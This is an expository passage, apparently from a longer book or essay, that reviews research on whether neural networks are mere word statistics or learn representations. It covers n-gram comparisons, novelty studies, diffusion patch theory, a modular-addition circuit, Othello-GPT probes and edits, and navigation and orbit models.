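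The noise-replay experiment also poses a problem for the argument about meaning. With the noise fixed, everything GPT2-XL wrote was determined in advance. But when Ravfogel and colleagues edited the model's stored location for the Louvre, more than half of its sentences about the museum changed to place it in Rome. The information stored in a deterministic system can therefore affect what it writes, whether or not that counts as meaning in the sense Karelin and colleagues intend.

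## How much of the output simpler statistical models predict

A fixed function that controls what a model writes could still be very simple. Someone can accept that a model's weights make it place the Louvre in Rome and reply that the weights hold little more than counts of which words follow which. This reply is stronger than an argument from the model's list of parts because it can be tested. If it is right, a program that only counts words should give nearly the same probabilities as the network. For small language models and some image generators, simple programs come surprisingly close to matching the network.

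### Text from counts and chance

An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences. The bigram model, with *n* = 2, looks only at the last word. Suppose the entire training text is "The dog saw the cat. The cat saw the bird. The bird sang." The word "the" occurs five times and "cat" follows it twice, so "cat" gets a probability of 0.4 after "the". Counting the full stop as a word, the whole model is this table:

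| Last word | Next word, with its probability |
|---|---|
| the | dog 0.2, cat 0.4, bird 0.4 |
| dog | saw 1 |
| cat | saw 0.5, full stop 0.5 |
| bird | sang 0.5, full stop 0.5 |
| saw | the 1 |
| sang | full stop 1 |

Starting from "the", random draws will produce "The dog saw the bird" 4% of the time, which is a sensible sentence that isn't in the training text. Slightly under 1% of the time, they will produce "The dog saw the cat saw the bird sang". Every pair of neighbouring words in that string is in the training text, but when the model reaches the second "saw", it has no record of the first.

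Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, generated imitation English from letter and word statistics without a computer. To imitate letter pairs, he opened a book at random and wrote down a letter. He turned to another page, read until he met that letter again, and wrote down the one after it. The book supplied the probabilities, so he didn't need a table. When each letter depended on the previous two, the result began "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE", which looks like English but isn't. Choosing words by their overall frequency gave "REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD APT". Choosing each word based on the previous one gave "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER".

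Shannon noticed that his samples stayed coherent over about twice the range that his method took into account. He concluded that a sufficiently complex random process could satisfactorily represent a source such as English. He stopped at word pairs because the labour "becomes enormous at the next stage". On the reductive view, a language model is simply a later stage of the same series, with a computer doing the labour.

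Most longer sequences never occur in the training text, a problem that computers don't solve. In the toy text, "dog saw the" occurs once, before "cat", so a model that uses three words of context would rule out "The dog saw the bird". The usual remedy is back-off, which drops the earliest word of the context and counts again. "Saw the" occurs twice, once before "bird", which gives 0.5. One popular method multiplies this by 0.4 as a penalty for the shorter context, so "bird" scores 0.2.

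### Rules that match a network's next word

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how closely simple counting rules can reproduce a modern network's predictions. He trained a model with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. He then built 378 counting rules, each of which looks at up to seven of the latest tokens and keeps, drops or blanks out each one. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed exactly those words in the training text. Another drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog". A third replaces "tired" with a blank that matches any word, so it also counts what followed "the brown dog" and other phrases of that form.

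For each token in 100 new stories, Nguyen found the rule whose probabilities were closest to the network's. The rule and the network had the same top word in 79% of cases. For a larger model with 1.4 billion weights and text from Wikipedia, the figure was 68%. The rules also matched some of the network's mistakes. Where a story continued "Roxy loved to climb", both the network and the closest rule had "play" as the top word, and the rule ignored Roxy's name. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of similarity than shared correct predictions, because any two good predictors will agree when both are right.

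These percentages depend on choosing the rule afresh for every token, with the network's prediction in view. Nguyen also tested a single fixed rule, which always uses the longest stretch of recent tokens that occurs in the training text. On TinyStories, the two methods compare as follows:

| Most tokens of context allowed | Closest rule, chosen for each token | One fixed back-off rule |
|---|---|---|
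| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 55% | 49% |
| 5 | 70% | 55% |
| 7 | 79% | 57% |

On Wikipedia the fixed rule reached only 44%. So on both collections more than 20 percentage points come from picking the rule after seeing the network's answer. Some of that may be luck, because 378 rules offer many candidate words. The rest arises because the rules don't describe what determines which parts of the context matter at each point. Nguyen calls his result a description and not an explanation because nobody can say in advance which rule will fit.

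With enough rules, some rule would always match, even if each one just gave a different word in the vocabulary a probability of 1. Nguyen therefore also measured what share of the total probability would have to move between words to turn the closest rule's prediction into the network's. This share was 74% for rules using one token of context and 27% for rules using up to seven. The longer rules therefore resemble the network's full predictions, but a considerable difference remains.

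### Three measurements and up to 98% of the variance

A stricter test fixes one formula in advance and applies it to every word. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, did this for 1,418 saved versions of language models, taken at different points in training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion weights. For tens of thousands of words in sentences from the web, none of which occurred in the training data, the formula estimated the logarithm of the probability that the model gave the word:

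log *p* = *a* + *b*₁ × log(frequency) + *b*₂ × log(5-gram probability) + *b*₃ × similarity

Frequency is how common the word is overall, and the 5-gram probability comes from counts with back-off. Similarity is how close the word is in meaning to the words before it, as "hive" is to "bees", calculated from a published list of word vectors. For each saved model, the researchers fitted one set of values for *a*, *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ across all the words.

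The formula used only three measurements, none of which involves grammar or facts, yet it explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' log probabilities. The pattern also varied little between kinds of network. Transformers and two other designs went through the same phases, first following word frequency and then longer and longer n-grams. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that any system that learns to predict text one word at a time may have to go through these phases. If so, the statistics of the text explain much of what such a system does, and its internal design matters less.

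But the 98% comes from early in training, when a model's predictions mostly follow how common each word is. Every model's best fit, between 86% and 98%, came at that stage. The fit then fell sharply, before levelling off for models with fewer than about half a billion weights, and it fell most for the largest models. At the end of training, the formula still explained at least half of the variance, even for the model with 12 billion weights.

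A formula that explains half of the variation still makes large errors, because its typical error shrinks only with the square root of the unexplained share. Compared with giving every word the same average value, a formula that explains 98% has errors about 14% as large, while one that explains 50% has errors 71% as large. Michaelov and colleagues point out that the largest models diverge from the formula in the same phase that they overtake the smaller ones on standard benchmarks, and suspect that these models have begun to use more complex cues.

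In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) found the same trend with different material. They used 3,085 sentence beginnings, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", that at least 100 people each had completed with one word. They ranked the possible next words by a 5-gram model's scores and by the probabilities from Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. The correlation between the rankings was 0.57 for the Pythia model with 70 million weights and 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion. Both figures may be too low because the 5-gram counts came from Wikipedia, which wasn't the Pythia models' main training text, but the two models differed in size and not in training data.

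In the bee example, the top five guesses of a model with 160 million weights include "new", a common word after "a" that has nothing to do with bees. The top five from the model with 2.8 billion weights include "colony" and what are probably the first parts of "hive" and "wasp", two answers people also gave. Across the whole collection, larger models ranked people's answers better and agreed less with the 5-gram scores.

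The models in these comparisons are all small by current standards, and none had gone through reinforcement learning. Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman test, has almost 20 times as many weights as the largest one in the study by Michaelov and colleagues. The trend suggests that short-range counts would explain less of a current chatbot's output, but outsiders can't easily check this because the counts come from training text, which most companies don't publish.

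### Copied text and new text

If a model only recombined counts, one might expect the passages it gives the highest probability to be copied from its training data. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, tested this on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. They had it continue quotations from Wikipedia articles on genetics, nuclear physics, drugs and cryptography, and picked out every run of six tokens that each had a probability of at least 0.9. They then searched the training data for each run.

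Only 41% of the 4,701 runs occurred in the training data. The share was highest for drugs, at 67%, and lowest for nuclear physics, at 25%. Between 7% and 11% of the runs in each subject appeared in fewer than five places, which suggests that the model had memorised a specific source. Other runs were stock phrases such as legal disclaimers. The 41% may be somewhat low, because the search tool split words into tokens differently from the model and could have missed some matches. It may also be too high, because about a fifth of the runs repeated part of the prompt, which itself came from the training data.

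So high confidence doesn't imply copying. But counting also produces new wording, so new wording isn't strong evidence against the counting view. The toy table produced "The dog saw the bird", which was not in its input, and Shannon's "frontal attack on an English writer" presumably appeared in none of his books. The result only adds to the evidence against lookup, which already failed as a general account because there are too many possible prompts.

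Generated text can also repeat old content in new words. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, therefore compared passages by meaning. They turned the complete training data of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models, into vectors and searched for the passage closest in meaning to each piece of generated text. For comparison, they did the same with human-written text that wasn't in the training data. When the models continued a real document, SmolLM's text was about as close to the training data as the human text was, and SmolLM2's was slightly closer. With no document to continue, both models' text stayed closer to the training data.

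In their comparisons, the larger SmolLM2 models produced less novel text than the smaller ones, which fits the idea that bigger models store more. Training on instructions, however, made answers more novel, and an answer can evidently become more novel by becoming less accurate. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, a SmolLM2 model with only pretraining answered that it isn't harmful, which was very close to existing text. The version trained on instructions warned of a blockage in the digestive system, and its answer scored as far more novel. The scoring program accepted both answers as correct, although the reference answer was that the gum passes through.

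In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge whether expressions in stories by people and by models were creative, and collected 8,618 judgements. To count as creative, an expression had to be original and make sense, both on its own and in context. Expressions with higher n-gram novelty, meaning rarer word sequences, were more likely to be judged creative, but only about 9% of the most novel quarter were. GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" was highly novel but made no sense in context. A human author's "Even when you're here, you're not here" uses very ordinary word sequences, but a writer found it creative because of what it revealed about a couple.

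In text from two open models, but not in human text, more unusual expressions were less likely to fit their context. This pattern matches the loss of coherence at high temperatures.

### Pictures made of patches

The reductive view's best result is in image generation, where a simple theory predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from the puzzle that a diffusion network that met its training objective perfectly could only copy its training pictures. The network has to estimate the clean picture behind a noisy one. If the only possible pictures are those in the training set, the best estimate is an average of them, each weighted by the probability that it was the source of the noisy one.

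Suppose a training set contains two single-pixel pictures, with brightness 0.2 and 0.8, and the noisy pixel is at 0.6 when the signal is at 0.9 of its full strength. There is still enough noise that the probability that the pixel came from the brighter picture is only about 60%, so the best estimate is 0.56, which matches neither picture. A step towards that estimate brings the pixel to about 0.59, with the signal at 0.99 of its full strength. With so little noise left, the probability of the brighter picture rises to 94%, and the best estimate moves closer to 0.8. By the last step the pixel has reached 0.8, an exact copy. With whole pictures, the same feedback ends in a copy of one training picture.

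Real networks copy their training pictures when they have few of them, as those of Kadkhodaie and colleagues did with up to 100 faces. With more pictures they usually don't, so something must prevent them from reaching the perfect solution. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire and colleagues, 2025) looks for the cause in the course of training. The term for this effect in its subtitle is "implicit dynamical regularization". Regularization is anything that keeps a network from fitting its examples too exactly, and it is implicit when it results from the training process without anyone adding a rule for it.

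Kamb and Ganguli look instead at the design of convolutional networks, which estimate each pixel from only a small window of pixels around it and apply the same weights at every position. Such a network can't compare the whole grid with whole training pictures. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible estimate under these restrictions, which is the old formula applied to patches. Each pixel moves towards the centres of the training patches that resemble its surroundings, wherever in a picture those patches came from.

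The result is a mosaic in which opposite corners of a new picture may follow patches from different training pictures. If a picture had 16 regions and each could follow any of 1,000 patches, there would be 10⁴⁸ possible pictures. Neighbouring patches must match where they overlap, so the true number is smaller, but it still grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to a trained network. The formula uses the training pictures and one adjustable setting, the size of the window at each stage, but needs no training itself. They ran the test on four standard collections of small images, showing handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. For the best-predicted network on each collection, the median agreement (*r*²) between the formula's picture and the network's was between 0.94 and 0.96,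 where 1 is a perfect correlation.

The theory also explains why image generators sometimes draw the wrong number of limbs. Late in the process the window is small, so while the network finishes one side of a shirt, nothing in the window shows how many sleeves the rest of the picture already has.

This theory achieves much more than Nguyen's rules. Its mechanism follows from known restrictions in the network's design, and nobody has to choose a new rule for each picture after seeing the output. In these small networks, a picture that looks original is a recombination of fragments. But the patches and the windows explain the picture, and the phrase "logic and randomness" leaves them out.

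The agreement weakens when the network includes attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect each other. On the collection of everyday objects, the median *r*² fell to about 0.77. Kamb and Ganguli report that attention seems to form coherent objects from what would otherwise be a mosaic of patches. The theory therefore misses what makes the objects in a picture recognizable. The image generators that most people use also rely on attention, and on captions.

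### What a good prediction leaves out

An average over words has the same weakness, because it counts every word equally. In the sentence "The sum of 7,823 and 4,567 is 12,390", counts from a large body of text could easily predict "of" after "sum" and would make "is" likely towards the end. They could hardly predict "12,390", because that sum has probably not been written often enough to count. A set of rules could match a model on most of the words in such answers and still get every total wrong. Michaelov and colleagues used test sentences with no capital letters after the first word, which excluded most names, such as "Canberra".

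Mismatches also add up over a passage. If each token matched independently 79% of the time, a run of 20 tokens would match completely about once in 110 attempts. Nguyen's rules also couldn't generate a passage on their own, because choosing among them requires the network's prediction.

When a simpler statistical model predicts the same word as the network, the match doesn't show how the network arrived at it. Similarly, the phrase "an apple" doesn't show whether the device that produced it picked the article or the fruit first. Human writing is predictable too. Shannon estimated that the structure of English, over stretches of up to about eight letters, determines roughly half of what people write, but this doesn't mean that people write by consulting letter counts.

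However, models follow short-range statistics more closely than people do. In the study by Jacobs and Grobol, 5-gram scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the models' probabilities and only 0.18 with people's answers. Michaelov and colleagues also cite experiments in which larger models kept favouring common word sequences where they were wrong. Models are also less accurate when the right answer is an improbable string. So these statistics seem to affect the output, not just correlate with it.

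A more decisive test uses text for which counts from the training data are useless. In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) invented many small artificial languages, each with random rules about which symbols may follow which. They trained networks on strings from some of the languages, then had them continue a prompt made of strings from a language not used in training. Transformers did this well. Their predictions closely resembled those of an n-gram model that takes its counts from the prompt instead of the training data. If a certain symbol had usually followed a sequence earlier in the prompt, the transformer gave that symbol a high probability when the sequence appeared again.

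This supports the reductive view in one respect, since the network was doing something very like counting. But the new language had its own rules, so no table of counts from the training text could have produced those predictions. The network had learned a procedure for counting and applied it to new material. Akyürek and colleagues also found parts of the network that seemed to carry out this procedure. When they built such parts into other networks by hand, those networks predicted ordinary English better.

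## Looking inside small networks trained on known rules

Akyürek and colleagues wrote the rules of their artificial languages, so they could tell what their networks had learned. Nobody has a complete list of the rules behind ordinary text, so when a chatbot answers well, it is hard to say what a correct internal representation would look like. Several teams have therefore trained small networks on data from sources with simple, known rules, such as arithmetic, a board game, a street map or the motion of planets. Researchers can work out from the rules what a network would have to represent, and then look for it.

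Small networks are also a fair test of the exclusion claim in its general form, which is that computation and chance can't produce representations. One network of any size that clearly has representations is enough to refute it.

### Reading a network and editing it

Suppose one layer of a network holds the numbers 0.8, 0.1 and −0.6 after the network processes "The keys to the cabinet". (Real layers hold hundreds or thousands of numbers.) A researcher records these numbers for many phrases, notes whether each subject is singular or plural, and looks for a formula that predicts this from the numbers. The researcher may find that the first number minus the third is positive after plural subjects and negative after singular ones. Here the result is 1.4, so the formula correctly gives "plural". This formula is a linear probe, which only multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the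 results. A nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network and can find information in more complicated arrangements.

A probe can be accurate even if the network never uses the information. A network trained to report whether two dice total more than seven receives both numbers as input, so its activity may also encode which die was higher. A probe could detect this even though the output doesn't depend on it. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself. If a network's activity only records the moves in a game, a large enough probe could learn the rules and calculate the position. As a check, researchers often run the same probe on an untrained network with random weights, where any success must come from the input or the probe.

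Researchers need an intervention to find out whether the network uses the information. In the "keys" example, they would change the first and third numbers until their difference was negative, leave everything else alone, and run the later layers as usual. If "is" now gets a higher logit than "are", those layers were using the pattern.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition, which means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number and keeping only the remainder. On a 12-hour clock, for example, five hours after nine is two. In their task, the divisor was 113. Each number was an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

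The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right and most of the others wrong, as a system that had memorised its examples would. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other 70% rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. It uses five circles at once. On the first circle, each step of 1 is a turn of 14/113 of a full circle, or about 44.6 degrees. To add 50 and 80, the network needs their angles on this circle, which are 70.1 and 328.1 degrees once full turns have been removed. It stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, about 0.34 and 0.94 for 50, and 0.85 and −0.53 for 80. It then combines them by two identities from school trigonometry:

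cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*

sin(*α* + *β*) = sin *α* cos *β* + cos *α* sin *β*

The first gives 0.34 × 0.85 + 0.94 × 0.53, or about 0.79, and the second gives about 0.62. These are the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees. The right answer is 130 − 113 = 17, and 17 steps around this circle also end at 38.2 degrees.

The network still has to turn an angle into a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. On each circle, an answer's score is the cosine of the angle between it and the sum, so an exact match scores 1. One circle alone doesn't separate the answers well. On the first, 25 lies only 3.2 degrees from 17 and scores almost as much. The two numbers are mostly further apart on the other four circles, which have steps of 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113.

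| Step, in parts of 113 | Score for 17 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

The real network gives the circles slightly different weights, but the principle is the same. Only the right answer scores highly on all five.

The researchers tested this explanation in several ways, since it could have been an accident of where they looked. They compared the values that feed into the logits with the cosines and sines of the summed angles, which accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance. Removing any one of the five circles from the network's output raised the penalty on its predictions considerably, while removing everything except the five circles lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the internal activity that carry the five cosines and five sines, the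 penalty rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked how the circle method developed during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised answers. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the circle method gradually formed, although accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. Then the memorised answers faded and that accuracy jumped. Weight decay, a common setting that keeps shrinking the weights, seems to cause this shift, because the circle method needs smaller weights than a store of memorised answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the network only memorised.

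After 1,400 training passes, the network had stored a few thousand sums and failed on most others. After 14,000, it could add. "Logic and randomness" describes the network at both stages, but the circles explain why it could add only at the later one.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes an alternative to the circle method for the same task. Roughly, the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The method works badly for two numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), networks without attention can learn algorithms that don't depend on the trigonometric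 identities. Two networks can therefore agree on every sum but reach it by different steps, like the cash register and the child.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method outside language-style networks too, in a diffusion model that does modular addition with images instead of number tokens.

This is about as complete as explanations of neural networks get. But the task is tiny and a single mechanism solves it, and the analysis still took a lot of manual work.

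### A board that nobody described

Arithmetic may seem a special case, since a network is made of arithmetic. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello instead. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In a row that reads "empty, white, black", Black may play on the empty square, which turns the white disc black.

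The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer, called Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, since the four central squares are full from the start. They never gave the network the rules, a picture of the board, or any sign that B4 is next to C4. They trained one version on about 140,000 real games, minus some held back for testing, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The second set came only from the rules of Othello and a random number generator, so "logic and randomness" fully describes that training data as well.

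In games that weren't in its training data, the version trained on random games ranked an illegal move first 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for the version trained on real games and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this. There are four possible opening moves. When Li and colleagues removed every game that began with a particular one of them from the training data, the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%. Some positions in the test could have arisen from other openings, but the sequences of moves were new.

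They then trained probes to tell from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. In the best layer of the network trained on random games, nonlinear probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares. In an untrained network they were wrong on about 26%, so the probes could not work out the board on their own. Linear probes did poorly, getting at least 20% of squares wrong in every layer.

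For the intervention, the researchers chose one disc to change in a game in progress, say from white to black. They adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe's output matched the altered board, repeated this in each later layer, and then had the network predict the next move. If the altered board had five legal moves, they took the network's five most probable moves and counted the legal moves that were missing and the illegal ones that were included. They did this for 1,000 positions that can occur in a game and 1,000 that can't. The impossible positions are the harder test because the training data contained nothing like them.

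In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found a simpler way to read the same board. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. The earlier linear probes had failed because "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, and a formula that only adds up weighted numbers can't reverse its output on alternate moves. "Mine" and "yours" also suit the task better, since the rule for a legal move is the same for both players.

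With this reading, the researchers could change a disc from "yours" to "mine" just by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activity in each layer. They could erase a disc in the same way. The table compares the predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and shows the average number of errors per position, with and without the edit.

| Change to the internal board | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
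|---|---|---|
| One disc changes colour, possible positions (nonlinear probe) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| One disc changes colour, impossible positions (nonlinear probe) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| One disc changes colour (linear probe) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| One disc disappears (linear probe) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Each edit changed only the internal board, not the list of moves, and the predictions changed to fit the edited board. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, re-created the linear probes and also got nearly perfect results from simple edits. Othello-GPT's internal board meets the definition of a learned representation. Nobody programmed it in, and training rewarded only the prediction of moves.

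The network can also find legal moves without first computing the complete board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough. Yet editing the network's internal board late in the game still worked, with an average of 0.112 errors, which suggests that the network uses both the board and the shortcut.

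Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, considered probes inadequate because they can pick up accidental correlations and reveal little about how the information is arranged as a whole. They trained seven language models of different designs on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, each model ranked an illegal move first less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, they failed between 2.8% and 6.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether the models had arranged the game in the same way. They looked for one linear transformation that would turn one model's internal activity into another's, much as turning one map of a town can make it match another drawn at a different angle. The matches scored between 69% and 97%.

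Yuan and Søgaard seem to overstate their result when they regard it as much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier work. The models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and on the random games these models still chose an illegal move about a quarter to a third of the time. The models could also agree because they share the same shortcuts rather than an internal board. The study's main contribution is to show that very different networks can learn the game. The edits remain the best evidence that a network uses an internal board.

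### Many small rules

A person following an Othello game from a list of moves would update the board after every move. As with the ball under the cups, Othello-GPT can't do this in a single forward pass, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. It still gets the board right, so it must use another method.

In the research report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, jylin04 (2024) concluded that the network combines many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, one unit in the second layer becomes active when the latest move is A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. The unit then shifts the network's internal board towards "theirs" on B4, C4 and D4. This is often right, but it is wrong if one of those discs belonged to the other player all along. Other units then have to outweigh the mistake in later layers. The rule also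 doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, which needs its own rules.

Units in the later layers detect arrangements that make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 such arrangements in the game, and units in just three layers reliably detected about 75% of them. jylin04 couldn't rule out that the network also contains a single compact procedure, but thought it probably contained only the collection of rules.

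This finding concerns how Othello-GPT calculates the board. It doesn't show that the network lacks a world model, although it is sometimes read that way. The rules are about discs on squares, and together they produce the board that researchers can read and edit. The finding does weaken the case for abstraction. Othello-GPT represents the board clearly, but its method is less tidy than the addition network's. A player who understood trapping would apply one idea everywhere, while the network seems to have learned it separately for different squares.

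### Good directions from an impossible map

If a network builds its model of the world from local rules, it may give correct answers in familiar cases and contradict itself elsewhere. The usual test, which checks whether the network's next token is legal, can easily miss these contradictions. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that ignores the game and picks a column at random would make a legal move in over 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

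The main experiment used a map of Manhattan simplified to 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides and turned each pair into a sequence of directions, such as "north, east, east". One transformer learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third from random walks through the city. By ordinary standards, all three did very well. Nearly 100% of the next turns they predicted were possible. When the first model was given two points that had never appeared together in training, it found the true shortest path 97% of the time. A linear probe could identify the current intersection from that model's activity 91% of the time.

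The researchers then tested whether each model treated different routes to the same place as equivalent. If two taxis reach the same corner by different streets and have the same destination, any onward route that is possible for one is possible for the other. The researchers had the model produce up to 30 continuations for the first taxi and checked whether it gave every turn in them a probability of at least 1% for the second. The test was strict, because a single failure counted against that corner. The model trained on shortest routes passed only 10% of the time, and the one trained on random walks passed 50% of the time. When the test covered only the next turn, the random-walk model passed every time, so its inconsistencies appeared further along the route.

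They also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a new one only when a route required it. For the random-walk model, the map included streets that supposedly ran north-west but headed east, and flyovers across other streets. As a control, the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors weren't just occasional random mistakes.

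To see whether this mattered in practice, the researchers forced detours by replacing some of each model's turns with possible turns chosen at random. The table shows how often each model still completed a valid route.

| Turns replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

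The first model's good directions didn't reveal that it is nearly useless for a driver who leaves the planned route. Its training routes never contained a wrong turn, so it had no examples of recovering from one. The random-walk model copes well, although its implied map is also impossible. But it also had about 30 times as many training routes and nearly 17 times as many weights, and the experiment can't separate the effects of route type, number of routes and model size.

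Li and colleagues' two Othello networks allow a closer comparison because they have the same design and size, but one was trained on random games and the other on real games. Vafa and colleagues tested whether each network allowed the same continuations after two sequences of moves that led to the same board. The random-game network passed 98% of the time, and the real-game network almost never did. When 10% of moves were replaced at random, the random-game network still completed 97% of games legally, compared with only 5% for the real-game network. Here too the random data set was much larger, and it covered far more of the game because good players avoid most of the positions that the rules allow. Without the consistency tests, the real-game network would have looked only slightly worse.

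### Orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies that grows with their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. His law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

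They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted each planet's next position almost perfectly (*R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is exact). They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, using the true force at 1% of the points in simulated orbits of our own solar system. It predicted the force poorly at the other points, although a model that already represented the force, or the masses and distances that determine it, should have needed few examples.

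In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's predicted forces. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the masses, and didn't involve distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found the correct law in every sample.

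Vafa and colleagues also applied the idea to Othello, giving networks small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A transformer that had already learned the game scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained one scored 0.71. Another kind of network, further trained to reconstruct the board, often got some discs wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. They concluded that such networks often recover "enough of" the board to find the next move.

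This result and the successful edits of Othello-GPT can both hold, because the two methods measure different things. An edit shows what a network uses for the task it has learned, while extra training on a new task shows which features the network most readily builds on. A network may use the board to choose moves even if the board isn't the easiest basis for learning a new task. The extra-training result matters for anyone who hopes that a model trained on scientific data will have discovered the laws behind it.

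The failure with orbits may come partly from how the positions were encoded. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring positions. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the order of the coordinates only roughly (*R*² of 0.86). A network is unlikely to learn a law that depends on distance from the sun if it doesn't represent that distance accurately.

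Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise in training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, probes read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they read the force better than the dimensions, with an *R*² of 0.999 for the force. The first network seems to have worked from the shape of the orbit, as Kepler did, and the second more from the force, as Newton did. The first also predicted long stretches of an orbit more accurately, because it was less sensitive to noise.

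The evidence for the Newton version is weaker than the 0.999 score makes it look. Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they didn't show that the network relies on the force. We might also expect a high score whatever the network does, because given two past positions, the force is very nearly the amount by which the next position departs from a straight line. A probe that reads the force may therefore be reading the network's prediction in another form.

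The Kepler version is more relevant to the exclusion claim. The original orbit model's failure to find Newton's law shows that it lacked one particular representation, but it could still have had others. Kepler predicted orbits without Newton's law because he had a good description of their shape. A network trained only to continue orbits could also do so by fitting an ellipse, without representing forces.

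### What a counterexample settles

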